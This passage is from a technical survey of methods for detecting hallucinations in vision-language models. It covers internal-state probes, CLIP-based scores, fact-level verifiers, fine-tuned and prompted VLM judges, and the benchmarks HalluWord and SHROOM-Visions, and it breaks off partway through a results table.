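HALP, by Kogilathota and colleagues, reads a model's internal states before the model writes its first word. The researchers collected 10,000 questions from six test sets, about two-thirds of them yes-or-no questions. Eight models answered them, and GPT-4 labeled each model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer. On 200 examples, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time.

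For each model, the researchers trained small neural networks on three kinds of input:

- Visual features are the average output of the image encoder, before the language model processes it.
- The vision-token state is the hidden state of the last image token.
- The query-token state is the hidden state of the last token of the question, which can draw on both the image and the question.

The table shows AUROC, with the two hidden states taken from the final layer.

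| Model | Visual features | Vision token | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 59.6% | 93.5% |
| Molmo 7B | 68.3% | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 61.7% | 77.4% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA | 61.1% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 72.4% | 68.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 77.0% | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| FastVLM 7B | 68.3% | 70.3% | 61.4% |

Probing the query token works best for every model except FastVLM. A system could use the probe's score to decline a risky question or send it to a stronger model. For Gemma 3, which hallucinated on about 11% of the questions, the probe caught 71% of the failures, and 57% of its warnings were correct. Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure these figures, so they are slightly optimistic.

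HALP's score cannot depend on the model's answer, so it estimates how likely the model is to fail on a question, not whether a particular answer is correct. For example, if a model is asked how many loaves are in the bakery window and random sampling produces "two" once and "four" another time, both answers get the same score.

Some of this ability probably comes from recognising difficult types of question. The models' average error rate was 46.9% on questions about video and the order of events, but 7.1% on questions about attributes. The probe on visual features never receives the question, so its 78.7% for Qwen2.5-VL must come from recognising images that tend to cause errors. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama and Phi-4, the probe on the query token already reached an AUROC of about 86% at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little to combine the question with the image.

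HALP does more than tell subject areas apart, since its average AUROC was still about 86% among attribute questions alone. For LLaVA, a probe on the query token did no better than guessing at the earliest layer but reached 84.5% a quarter of the way through the model, so the useful information appeared during processing. Kogilathota and colleagues do not report a probe trained only on the wording of the questions, which would show how much the image contributes.

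### Separating word position from internal evidence

A probe that scores finished captions can take a different shortcut by relying on an object's position in the text, because hallucinated objects tend to appear late. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows how this tendency can also distort the way attention is interpreted. When LLaVA-1.5 captioned 5,000 COCO photographs, its attention to the image was higher on average for real objects than for hallucinated ones. At most positions in the text, however, it was as high or higher for hallucinated objects.

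This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, and most hallucinated objects appear late in the caption. The following invented numbers produce the same pattern.

| Object | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share that are early | Average attention |
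|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Repetition has a similar effect, because captions usually mention a hallucinated object only once. Position and repetition are useful clues, but a network trained on all the inputs together may rely on them and make little use of the internal signals. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore train two networks and combine their outputs.

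Let x stand for the internal signals and e for the position and repetition of an object word. The main network receives both, but Zohrabi and colleagues resample its training data so that half of the objects are real at every value of e. Position and repetition alone then cannot predict the label. With equal shares of real and hallucinated objects, Bayes' rule gives the network's output f as:

f = P(x | real, e) ÷ [P(x | real, e) + P(x | hallucinated, e)]

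Rearranging this gives a likelihood ratio:

f ÷ (1 − f) = P(x | real, e) ÷ P(x | hallucinated, e)

The ratio measures how much more typical the internal signals are of a real object than of a hallucinated one in the same position. A smaller network, trained on the original data, estimates the prior g = P(real | e) from position and repetition. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

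odds that the object is real = [f ÷ (1 − f)] × [g ÷ (1 − g)]

Converting the odds to a probability gives the final score:

P(real | x, e) = f × g ÷ [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals for "woman" in the bakery description give f = 0.3. If the word comes late and g is 0.6, the probability that the woman is real is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28) = 39%. If it comes in the first sentence and g is 0.95, the probability rises to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035) = 89%. The prior helps when hallucinations occur late, as they usually do, but it can make the detector miss an early one.

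HaloProbe's AUROC was 93.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 91.8% for Shikra and 93.6% for MiniGPT-4, with labels from CHAIR. Its accuracy for LLaVA was 90.0%, but calling every object real would be about 84.6% accurate. The next table shows the LLaVA results when Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of the inputs with random noise.

| Inputs kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 93.5% |
| Attention and output scores | 92.1% |
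| Output scores, position and repetition | 82.8% |
| Position and repetition | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement over position and repetition comes from attention. HaloProbe measures attention separately for each of LLaVA's 1,024 attention heads, which preserves differences between heads that an overall average would lose. But the 92.1% result may partly reflect position, because attention to the image changes as the caption gets longer.

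The two-network design adds little on ordinary captions, where a single network trained on the original data already reached 92.2% accuracy. It helps more with hallucinated objects near the start of a caption and real ones near the end, raising accuracy from 52.7% to 62.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the detector is still unreliable on these objects.

HaloProbe's scores can be useful for editing captions. When GPT-5 removed the objects that HaloProbe had flagged, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL. F1, which here measures the balance between mentioning real objects and avoiding absent ones, did not get worse. However, CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so the probe may have learned to reproduce some of CHAIR's mistakes.

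### Reading patterns of attention

DHCP (2025) trains a small classifier on the raw attention weights between the text and the image. A hallucinated answer may have a recognisable attention pattern even if its total attention to the image is normal. Nguyen and colleagues describe DHCP's results as decent, but note that it classifies a whole sentence and cannot identify the wrong word. *MHSA* (2026) describes how to train a similar detector for individual words. The describing model captions a set of training images, and the researchers save the attention weights for each noun and label the noun as real or hallucinated.

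Other probes summarise attention before classifying it. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) uses three numbers per attention head to describe how the head divides its attention among sources. Across six models, its average AUROC was 97.0% on tests with fixed answers and 89.5% on generated text. This was more than a point better than *VIB-Probe* (2026), which compresses the much larger vectors that attention heads output to keep the information relevant to hallucination.

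Attention and hidden states may also contain different information. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) trains separate detectors on each and then trains another classifier to combine their scores. This gave a higher AUROC than using any single representation or joining all the inputs into one long vector.

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) preserves the connections between tokens by building a graph. The graph includes the response tokens, along with the image patches and question tokens that receive the most attention. Each point carries a hidden state, and the strongest attention weights become links. The detector then alternates between three kinds of network to process the graph. One passes information along the links, another uses the layout of the image patches, and the third follows the order of the response.

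UniProbe reached an F1 of 63.1% on POPE, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method. At that score, a detector with equal precision and recall would still miss more than a third of the hallucinations. Another version checks words as the model generates them and makes the model choose again when the risk of hallucination is too high. This reduced object hallucinations by up to 55% and increased running time by only 6%.

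### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on LLaVA's hidden states cannot be applied directly to Qwen's. The vectors may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position can represent different things in each model. The models may also split words into different tokens.

OmniProbe, by Shi and colleagues, learns a translation between the two sets of vectors. The researchers train a probe on labelled LLaVA responses, after compressing LLaVA's hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 256. They then take unlabelled responses from another model, such as Qwen, and run the same text through LLaVA. Each word now has a vector u from Qwen and a compressed vector z from LLaVA. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises:

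Σ ‖W(u − mean of u) − (z − mean of z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part makes the translated Qwen vectors resemble LLaVA's. The λ term discourages large weights, which reduces overfitting. After this step, the detector translates Qwen's hidden states and gives them to the unchanged LLaVA probe. It no longer needs to run LLaVA.

The table compares this probe with similar probes, each trained on labels for one model's own responses. Shi and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's labels out of training, so that model has no probe of its own.

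| Model being checked | F1, own probe | F1, LLaVA probe | AUROC, own probe | AUROC, LLaVA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2% | 53.0% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0% | 55.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1% | 42.1% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1% | 47.2% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | 47.8% | – | 91.1% |

F1 falls by 2 to 12 points after the transfer, although AUROC barely changes. Only 6.4% of GLM's words are hallucinated, so a small increase in false alarms can greatly reduce precision without changing AUROC much. Part of the loss in F1 may come from reusing LLaVA's threshold, but GLM's AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold, also falls from 46.2% to 36.0%.

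Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the six models as the source, which gave 30 source-target pairs. The average F1 on the other five models ranged from 49.1% to 53.9%, depending on the source. LLaVA had the lowest average, but it isn't necessarily the worst source, because the other averages include LLaVA as a target, and its frequent hallucinations make a high F1 easier to reach.

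On a version of HalLoc, where all six models read the same text with planted errors, the average F1 over the 30 pairs was 84.9%. The higher score probably reflects easier errors more than better transfer. The translation also needed little unlabelled text in this experiment. With LLaVA as the source, the average F1 was 78.5% with 100 responses, 84.8% with 5,000, and 85.2% with all 80,667.

### When a probe is worth its cost

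A probe takes little time to run. HALP's takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to write a 100-token answer. Labeling the responses used to train a probe takes more work. Two large models produced most of HalluWord's labels, but about 15,000 responses, one in six, still needed some human review. OmniProbe avoids repeating the labeling for every new model, but the original probe still needs labeled responses.

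Automatic labels cost less but cover fewer kinds of error. Samuel and colleagues adapt UniProbe to a new model by having that model caption photographs and labelling the captions with CHAIR, so the new labels cover only errors about objects.

Accuracy can also fall on new kinds of images and tasks, as it did for TruthLens on Objects365. OmniProbe's main test does not measure this, because its training and test questions come from the same five datasets. HALP's average AUROC was only 69.4% on questions about people, landmarks and general knowledge, even though its training data included such questions.

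Changing the prompt can cause a similar loss if the probe has learned where in the text errors usually appear. Sun and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their classifier may not work outside image captioning. Chen and colleagues found that detectors relying on word position fell to nearly chance level when position was no longer informative.

A probe is most useful for checking large amounts of text from one open model on one kind of task. It needs new labelled examples whenever the model or the task changes, and access to the internals of that model or, failing that, of a substitute.

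## Can a second model check the description against the image?

A detector can give the image and the finished description to a second model instead of reading the describing model's internals. The simplest methods return one number for how well the image and the text match. Others check each claim separately, or use a VLM judge, a second vision-language model that reads the description and marks what is wrong.

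### One score for a whole caption

The version of CLIPScore that Hessel and colleagues tested in 2021 represents the whole image and the whole caption as vectors of only 512 numbers each, so a single wrong word may barely change the score. Suppose a correct description of the bakery has a cosine similarity of 0.31 to the photograph, and the same description with a green bicycle has 0.30. The scores are 0.78 and 0.75, and neither shows which word is wrong.

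Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on FOIL, a set of COCO captions with one noun phrase swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". Across 32,000 images, CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But this test compares two captions for the same image, while a detector normally has only one and must classify a score such as 0.75 as low or normal for that image. FOIL also swaps only nouns, so the result is little evidence of how well CLIPScore detects wrong colours or counts.

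*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a whole-caption score responds to small corrections. Wada and colleagues asked 11 systems to find and correct errors in image descriptions. The systems' F1 for finding the errors ranged from 0.8% to 45.2%, but the CLIP-based scores of the corrected text ranged only from 64.0 to 66.1. These scores also included similarity to a human-written caption. Wada and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the unchanged text, which dominates the vector representing the description.

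CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens, so longer descriptions have to be split. Later work, such as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), adapts CLIPScore to assess individual words.

### Checking one claim at a time

FaithScore, by Jing and colleagues, checks an answer fact by fact instead of relying on a single vector. ChatGPT picks out the descriptive parts of the answer and splits them into "atomic facts" about objects, relations, colours, counts and other properties. A visual entailment model then tests whether the image supports each fact.

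The score is the share of facts that pass:

FaithScore = Σ s(fact, image) ÷ number of facts

Here s is 1 if the image supports the fact and 0 if it does not. The bakery description contains ten facts, and seven are correct, so a perfect verifier would give it 0.70. Suppose the verifier instead wrongly rejects the dog's three legs and wrongly accepts the four loaves. These two mistakes cancel in the average, so the score is still 0.70. A plausible overall score therefore does not show that the method found the right errors.

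FaithScore also has a sentence-level version, which is the share of descriptive sentences that contain no hallucination. Three of the four sentences about the bakery contain an error, so this score is 0.25.

Each step can introduce mistakes. ChatGPT separated description from interpretation correctly 90.7% of the time. The most accurate verifier, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85.1% of the facts correctly, compared with 82.4% for OFA, an earlier vision-language model. If a verifier were 85% accurate on both correct and hallucinated facts, and 20 of 200 facts were hallucinated, it would catch 17 hallucinations but also flag 27 correct facts. Most of its warnings would be false alarms.

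UniHD, the method in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), adds specialised tools. GPT-4 or Gemini extracts the claims and writes questions that determine which tool should check each one. For the bakery description, an object detector could look for the woman, a text reader could check the name on a sign, and a web search could check a claim that the bakery opened in 1923. The same model then uses the results to judge each claim.

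On UniHD's own benchmark, MHaluBench, the tools helped modestly. Wada and colleagues list the average of its F1 scores for hallucinated and correct claims as 81.6% with GPT and 77.4% with Gemini. The same models scored about three points lower when prompted with two examples and no tools. Like ALOHa, UniHD can wrongly flag a correct claim if its object detector misses something.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLaVA-1.5's lead over OFA suggested that a general vision-language model could replace a specialised verifier, and many newer systems give one such model the image and the whole response together. *OmniHallu* (2026) still checks claim by claim, and applies this to several media and to generated content as well as descriptions. Its benchmark contains 10,000 human-verified samples. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* lists such methods'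 reliance on outside models and limited speed as open problems.

### Prompting a judge

A VLM judge can answer a yes-or-no question about a claim, give a score, or copy out the words it marks as wrong. Copying out words gives the most precise result but needs more detailed instructions. *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) describes a prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The prompt defines five types of error and instructs the model to return the exact wrong words, an error type and a confidence value. A program then finds those words in the original response.

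The prompt also said that hallucinations were common, because about 75% of the training responses contained one. This made the model flag errors more readily. As Athar and colleagues point out, it could also make the model rely on the expected error rate instead of the photograph. The same prompt would be a poor choice for checking descriptions from a model that rarely hallucinates.

The judge's confidence values were not useful. It gave 98.8% of the marked passages the maximum value, although all three human annotators agreed on only 8.1% of the marked passages in the training data. Athar and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on this data, but it gave 93.9% of its passages the lowest value. They therefore kept the judge's passages and gave higher confidence to those that overlapped with the smaller model's.

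*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) also pairs a small model with a large one, using one set of scores from a two-token probe on a 4-billion-parameter model and another from a prompted judge with about 400 billion parameters. According to the paper, fine-tuning the large model on only 15,000 labelled examples would be a poor use of computation. The judge's prompt can also include text that a separate program reads from the image, which may help with misread signs.

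### Training a judge on marked errors

Fine-tuning teaches a judge which words annotators consider wrong. Most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Athar and colleagues trained 0.57% of their smaller model's parameters in about 80 minutes. On 50 development examples, the fine-tuned model and the prompted model ten times its size each had about 51% overlap with the annotators' marks. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. Their combined system reached only 32% on the official English test.

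ZINA uses two fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The first lists the words it flags as wrong and the type of each error. An ordinary program then tags those words in the description, which avoids copying errors. The second model checks each tagged passage in context and either removes the tag or keeps it and suggests a correction.

Wada and colleagues tested ZINA on 400 descriptions. The table shows F1 for finding the wrong words and their types.

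| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B | F1 |
|---|---|
| One step, no fine-tuning | 21.3% |
| One step, fine-tuned | 21.9% |
| Two steps, no fine-tuning | 35.2% |
| Two steps, fine-tuned (ZINA) | 45.2% |

Fine-tuning helped much more once the task had two steps. But without fine-tuning, the second step lowered the F1 of the 32-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT from 19.1% to 12.8%. Wada and colleagues also report that ZINA is slow and often misses hallucinations, possibly because the second model is too cautious.

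ZINA also receives a detailed caption written by a person, so it is not reference-free. Wada and colleagues chose this design because object detectors and text readers are unreliable. Much of a judge's performance seems to come from the caption, since GPT-4o, given the same captions, had an F1 score of 29.4% with the image and 27.0% without it. These F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can check a description from the image alone.

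In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that need no reference caption once trained. They collected answers to questions from eight datasets and checked them against the known correct answers. Gemini-3-Pro marked and classified the errors in the wrong answers. It also inserted errors into the right answers and recorded where they were. This produced nearly 30,000 training examples for the judges, two Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

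After ordinary fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward is:

reward = format × (0.7 × detection + 0.3 × type)

detection = average overlap × exp(−(n − m)² ÷ m)

Format is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The judge marks n passages and the correct labels contain m. The average overlap is the total intersection over union of the best-matching passages, divided by m. The type score uses the same calculation but counts only passages with the correct error type.

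Suppose the correct labels for the bakery description are "green", "four" and "woman", and the judge marks "green" and "four loaves". The overlaps are 1 and 0.5, so the average over the three labels is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.50. The judge missed one passage, so the exponential factor is 0.72 and the detection score is 0.36. If both types are correct, the reward is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.40. Marking six passages would reduce the exponential factor to 0.05, which discourages the judge from marking everything.

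The 8-billion-parameter HalluScope model averaged an F1 of 64.0% on MHALO, a benchmark of 2,000 responses. Its base model scored 36.9% and Gemini-3-Pro scored 58.6%. Much of the lead over Gemini came from mathematics and geometry. On image descriptions from M-HalDetect, HalluScope scored lower than Gemini (47.2% against 48.4%) but did better on a stricter measure of where the errors begin and end (45.3% against 41.6%).

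A possible weakness of the training procedure is that it does little to teach the judge to leave a fully correct description unmarked. Both ways of making examples produce text that contains an error, and the reward formula doesn't work when m is 0.

A trained judge can detect hallucinations from its hidden states, without generating a written verdict. In *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B to score every character of a response this way in a single pass. Their prompt contains the response twice because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In the first copy, the hidden state for "green" can't reflect the next word, "bicycle", but tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. On hallucinated answers in two development sets, repeating the response raised the overlap with the annotators' marks from 28% to 33% and from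 24% to 29%.

### Turning several verdicts into a probability

A single judge's confidence is often unreliable, but disagreement between judges can show which errors are doubtful. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* describes a committee of five judges from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. One was prompted with examples, and the other four were fine-tuned on different samples of the training data to make their mistakes less alike.

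Each judge copies the response and puts tags around the wrong words. A tag gives the type of error and one of three probabilities (about 0.33, 0.67 or 1), which represent how many of three annotators would probably agree. The prompted judge also sees six labelled examples with similar images, questions and responses. The committee then computes a probability for every character:

probability = sum of the probabilities from judges that flagged the character ÷ number of judges

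Suppose three of the five judges flag "green" with probabilities of 1, 0.67 and 0.67. The committee's probability for "green" is then 2.34 ÷ 5 = 0.47. If only one judge flags "bicycle", the committee discards the mark because a mark needs at least two votes. In all four languages, the committee matched the annotators better than any single judge did, both in how far the marks overlapped and in how characters ranked by probability.

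The judges' agreement partly reflects human agreement. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators had marked a character that no judge flagged, compared with 2.07 for a character that all five flagged. But the committee's two-vote rule still leaves out a lot of text that at least one annotator considered wrong. Multiplying the averages by the number of characters in each group shows that about 70% of the annotators' marks fell on characters with fewer than two votes, though some of these marks are debatable, since most came from a single annotator.

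Vázquez and colleagues report that the TÜRKSAT team used a judge ensemble to train a faster detector. The team's early systems combined the outputs of several prompted judges into a probability for each character. Later versions used these probabilities to train Qwen vision-language models as token classifiers, a process called distillation. If the judges together give "green" a probability of 0.6, the classifier learns to output about 0.6 for that word. It can then score a new response without running the judges.

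TÜRKSAT trained classifiers on both the judges' labels and labels from the competition, combined several of them, and chose separate thresholds for each language. It scored highest in English, while Vroom-Vroom led in the other three languages. Distillation moves most of the computation into training, but the classifier may learn the judges' mistakes.

### What a judge costs

A judge can check any model's text without retraining, although its accuracy may fall if a new describing model makes different kinds of mistakes.

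A judge model usually needs more time and hardware than CLIPScore, which takes about 0.015 seconds per image-caption pair on one consumer graphics card. Athar and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge took about 15 seconds per response on three cards with 48 GB of memory each. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge was even slower, at about 21 seconds, probably in part because it marked more passages per response.

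Judges that write their verdicts are slow because they generate one token at a time. A Vroom-Vroom judge copies the whole response with tags added, and the committee does this five times. A probe needs only one pass through a model, plus a small classifier. In Vroom-Vroom's tests, probes located errors about as well as the individual judges but ranked characters less accurately than the committee.

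*SpanCalib-VLM*, another SHROOM-Visions system, combines two kinds of model that have a similar trade-off between them. Fine-tuned judges that write their answers find wrong passages well but are slow and overconfident. Classifiers that label every token are faster and have more reliable confidence values, but they miss more errors.

A judge also makes visual errors of its own. In examples from HalluScope and ZINA, Gemini-3-Pro failed to notice that a count of six was wrong, and GPT-4o failed to notice that the names of bookshops had been misread. The risk is higher for small details when a system shrinks the image. Athar and colleagues resized every photograph to 448 by 448 pixels for their smaller judge and warn that this may remove details needed for reading and counting.

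### Does a related judge repeat the same mistakes?

A judge model related to the model it checks might accept the errors it would have made itself. If both use the same image encoder and it makes a red bicycle in the shade look green, both language models receive the same misleading information. Models trained on similar text may also both tend to describe a dog as having four legs, even when the one in the image has three.

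FaithScore's verifier tests give some evidence on this. Jing and colleagues measured how accurately several models judged facts from LLaVA's and InstructBLIP's answers.

| Verifier | Accuracy on LLaVA's facts | Accuracy on InstructBLIP's facts |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| mPLUG | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| LLaVA | 67.3% | 67.1% |
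| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |

LLaVA judged both its own answers and the other model's poorly. Most of the other verifiers were one to four points more accurate on LLaVA's facts than on the other model's, while LLaVA was barely more accurate. This difference could reflect a small effect of shared mistakes, but LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's close successor, shows no such effect. BLIP-2, on which InstructBLIP builds, shows no clear pattern either. The test could also miss shared mistakes because it combines correct and hallucinated facts in one accuracy figure, and shared mistakes would appear mainly as hallucinated facts that the judge accepts.

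HalluScope's larger judge started as Qwen3-VL-8B. Jin and colleagues gave the judge's explanations to two describing models and let them revise their answers four times. On AMBER, a test with 1,004 images, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 54.2% to 52.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Mistakes shared by the judge and Qwen would produce this difference. However, Qwen's descriptions also mentioned far more of the objects in the images, so its remaining errors may have been harder to find.

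Results on Jin and colleagues' own benchmark suggest the opposite. Feedback raised Qwen's accuracy from 68.8% to 81.2%, removing 40% of its errors, and LLaVA's from 33.0% to 50.3%, removing 26%. A general warning that the answer might be wrong raised Qwen's accuracy to 76.8%, so most of its improvement did not depend on the judge's diagnosis. Together, the two tests do not show whether HalluScope is especially poor at catching its base model's errors.

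Using unrelated judges is sensible, but it may not be enough. Vroom-Vroom's five judges came from three model families, yet about 45% of the characters that annotators marked were not flagged by any judge. Adding probes did not improve the committee, because the probes made much the same errors as the judges. All these systems were trained on the same dataset or given examples from it, so they may have acquired the same tendencies even where their image encoders differed.

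## How do the kinds of detector compare on recent tests, and which errors do they miss?

Three recent tests each compare many detectors on the same text. HalluWord, by Shi and colleagues, has 9,000 short answers with a label for every word. In SHROOM-Visions, a competition that Vázquez and colleagues describe, 27 teams had to score every character of almost 4,900 answers. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check about 104,000 sentences, mostly from detailed captions.

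| | HalluWord | SHROOM-Visions | HalDec-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Six open models | Five open models and human writers | Ten captioning models, plus prompts for five image generators |
| Unit scored | Word | Character | Sentence |
| How common errors are | 8.5% of words | 81.5% of answers contain one | 16% of sentences |
| Main measure | F1 | Correlation and overlap | AUROC |

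### Probabilities, probes and judges on the same answers

For HalluWord, Shi and colleagues took 1,500 questions from five datasets and had all six models answer each one. Half of the images are AI-generated. The answers average about ten words, and 57% of them contain at least one hallucinated word.

The table shows F1 for finding hallucinated words. The average covers five of the six models. Shi and colleagues kept the labels for the sixth, Qwen3.5-4B, out of training, so its column shows how well a detector handles a new model. The first row follows from the share of hallucinated words.

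| Detector | Kind | Average F1 | F1 on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every word | Baseline | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Token negative log-likelihood | Probability score | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| HalluScope-8B | Judge trained on other data | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Prompted judge | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Prompted judge | 53.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompted judge | 57.6% | 52.4% |
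| Best probes | Trained separately for each model | 57.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Prompted judge | 62.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Prompted judge | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| OmniDetect-27B | Judge trained on HalluWord | 70.1% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Prompted judge | 70.5% | 65.8% |

Token likelihood was only about nine points better than flagging every word. Its threshold may be part of the problem, because Shi and colleagues set it on LLaVA's answers and reused it for the other models. But token likelihood also did poorly on AUPRC, which needs no threshold, scoring 16.6% compared with 58.4% for the best probe and 75.4% for OmniDetect. Guessing would score about 9%.

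Shi and colleagues tested nine judges. The best scored clearly higher than the probes, but five scored below the best probes, so the choice of judge matters at least as much as the choice between a judge and a probe. A probe on a small model can beat a prompted model with 72 billion parameters if the probe is trained on labelled examples of the same kind of answer.

Those examples also train the probes and OmniDetect on the annotators' rules, such as marking the smallest word that carries the mistake. This gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they spot errors, because a prompted judge gets only a short instruction. If the annotators marked all three words of "in front of" and the judge marks only "front", it gets one hit and two misses, although it found the error. HalluScope was trained on data labelled under different rules, which may explain part of its low score.

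GPT-6.1-sol has a different advantage because it helped to make the labels. Shi and colleagues gave it and Claude 5.0 Opus the correct answers, had each mark the errors, and kept the labels for the 83% of responses on which the two agreed exactly. A mistake that both models made would therefore count as correct. GPT-6.1-sol was not given the correct answers in the comparison, but it probably still tended to mark the same words. Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had no part in the labelling, scored within about a point of GPT-6.1-sol, so the difference is not good evidence that GPT-6.1-sol is better.

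AUROC makes all the trained detectors look stronger than F1 does. The best probe averaged an AUROC of 92.4%, and OmniDetect averaged 96.0%. Much of each score comes from easy comparisons, because answers are full of words like "the" and "is", which are rarely wrong. Accuracy is even less informative, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right for about 90.7% of words, and the most accurate probe was right for 92.0%.

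At its chosen threshold, OmniDetect found 68% of the hallucinated words on average. On Qwen3.5-4B's answers it found 61%, and the reported figures imply that about 69% of the words it flagged were hallucinated.

### What a missing reference costs

OmniDetect starts from Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model. It reads the image, the question and the finished answer. A small added layer turns the hidden state at the last token of each word into a probability of hallucination. Training has two stages:

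1. The model learns from HalluWord's labels for five of the six describing models. Only the added layer and a set of small LoRA matrices change.
2. Shi and colleagues make two copies of the result. One copy, the teacher, also receives the correct answer and stays fixed. The other copy, the student, does not see the correct answer and learns to output the same probabilities as the teacher.

If the teacher gives a word probability q and the student gives it p, the loss for that word in the second stage is:

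loss = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a model describes the red bicycle outside the bakery as green. The teacher is given the correct answer and assigns "green" a 0.9 probability of being hallucinated. The loss is 0.55 if the student assigns it 0.4, and falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 0.8.

Shi and colleagues also gave the finished detector the correct answer, to see how much it would help.

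| Version | Average F1 | F1 on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 57.6% | 52.4% |
| Trained on labels only | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| OmniDetect | 70.1% | 64.5% |
| OmniDetect with the correct answer | 74.2% | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement over prompting comes from the labels. The teacher adds one or two points over a version trained on labels alone for the same number of steps.

The last row directly measures how much a detector loses by working without a reference. It loses about four points on familiar models and six on the new one. Both losses are much smaller than the gap between 74.2% and a perfect score, so most of OmniDetect's mistakes have some other cause.

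One cause is that a correct answer covers only what the question asked. Knowing that the bicycle is red shows that "green" is wrong, but not whether the bicycle leans against the wall. A correct answer also wouldn't resolve disagreement about which words to mark. The measurement may understate the value of a reference, because the student was never trained to use one. A detector trained with correct answers in its input might gain more than four points, and so might one that received a full caption.

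### Scoring against three annotators

In SHROOM-Visions, 27 teams made 623 submissions. Three annotators reviewed each answer, so the share who marked a given character is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Vázquez and colleagues compare these shares with each system's probabilities in three ways.

The first measure is the Spearman correlation over all the characters in an answer, which measures how closely the system's ranking of characters matches the annotators'. The second, intersection over union, counts a character as marked if it has any probability above 0, so a very low probability counts as much as certainty. The third, labelled correlation, computes the correlation separately for each type of error and averages the results.

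Suppose all three annotators marked "four" in "There are four loaves", and a system gives every character of "four loaves" a probability of 0.8. The overlap is 4 ÷ 11, or 0.36, and the correlation is 0.46. If the system instead gives "four" 0.9 and the rest of the phrase 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.74, but the overlap stays at 0.36. To improve the overlap, the system has to give the doubtful characters a probability of exactly 0.

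Labelled correlation also falls when a system assigns the wrong error type. Kulakov and colleagues give the example "There are five apples and a banana" for an image of exactly three apples, where "five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention. A system that marks both passages perfectly but labels both as inventions scores 1 on both correlation and overlap. If a missed type counts as 0, its labelled correlation is only about 0.38.

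In English, the NSU team's correlation was 0.460, close to the top third of entries, but its labelled correlation was 0.217. ACL's *Second CFP*, the call for participation, listed four types of error, and the evaluation used a fifth, "other", for everything else.

The best scores in each language average 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap. The best average for labelled correlation is 0.46. The next table shows selected systems' average scores across the four languages.

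| System | Kind | Correlation | Labelled correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vroom-Vroom | Committee of judges | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
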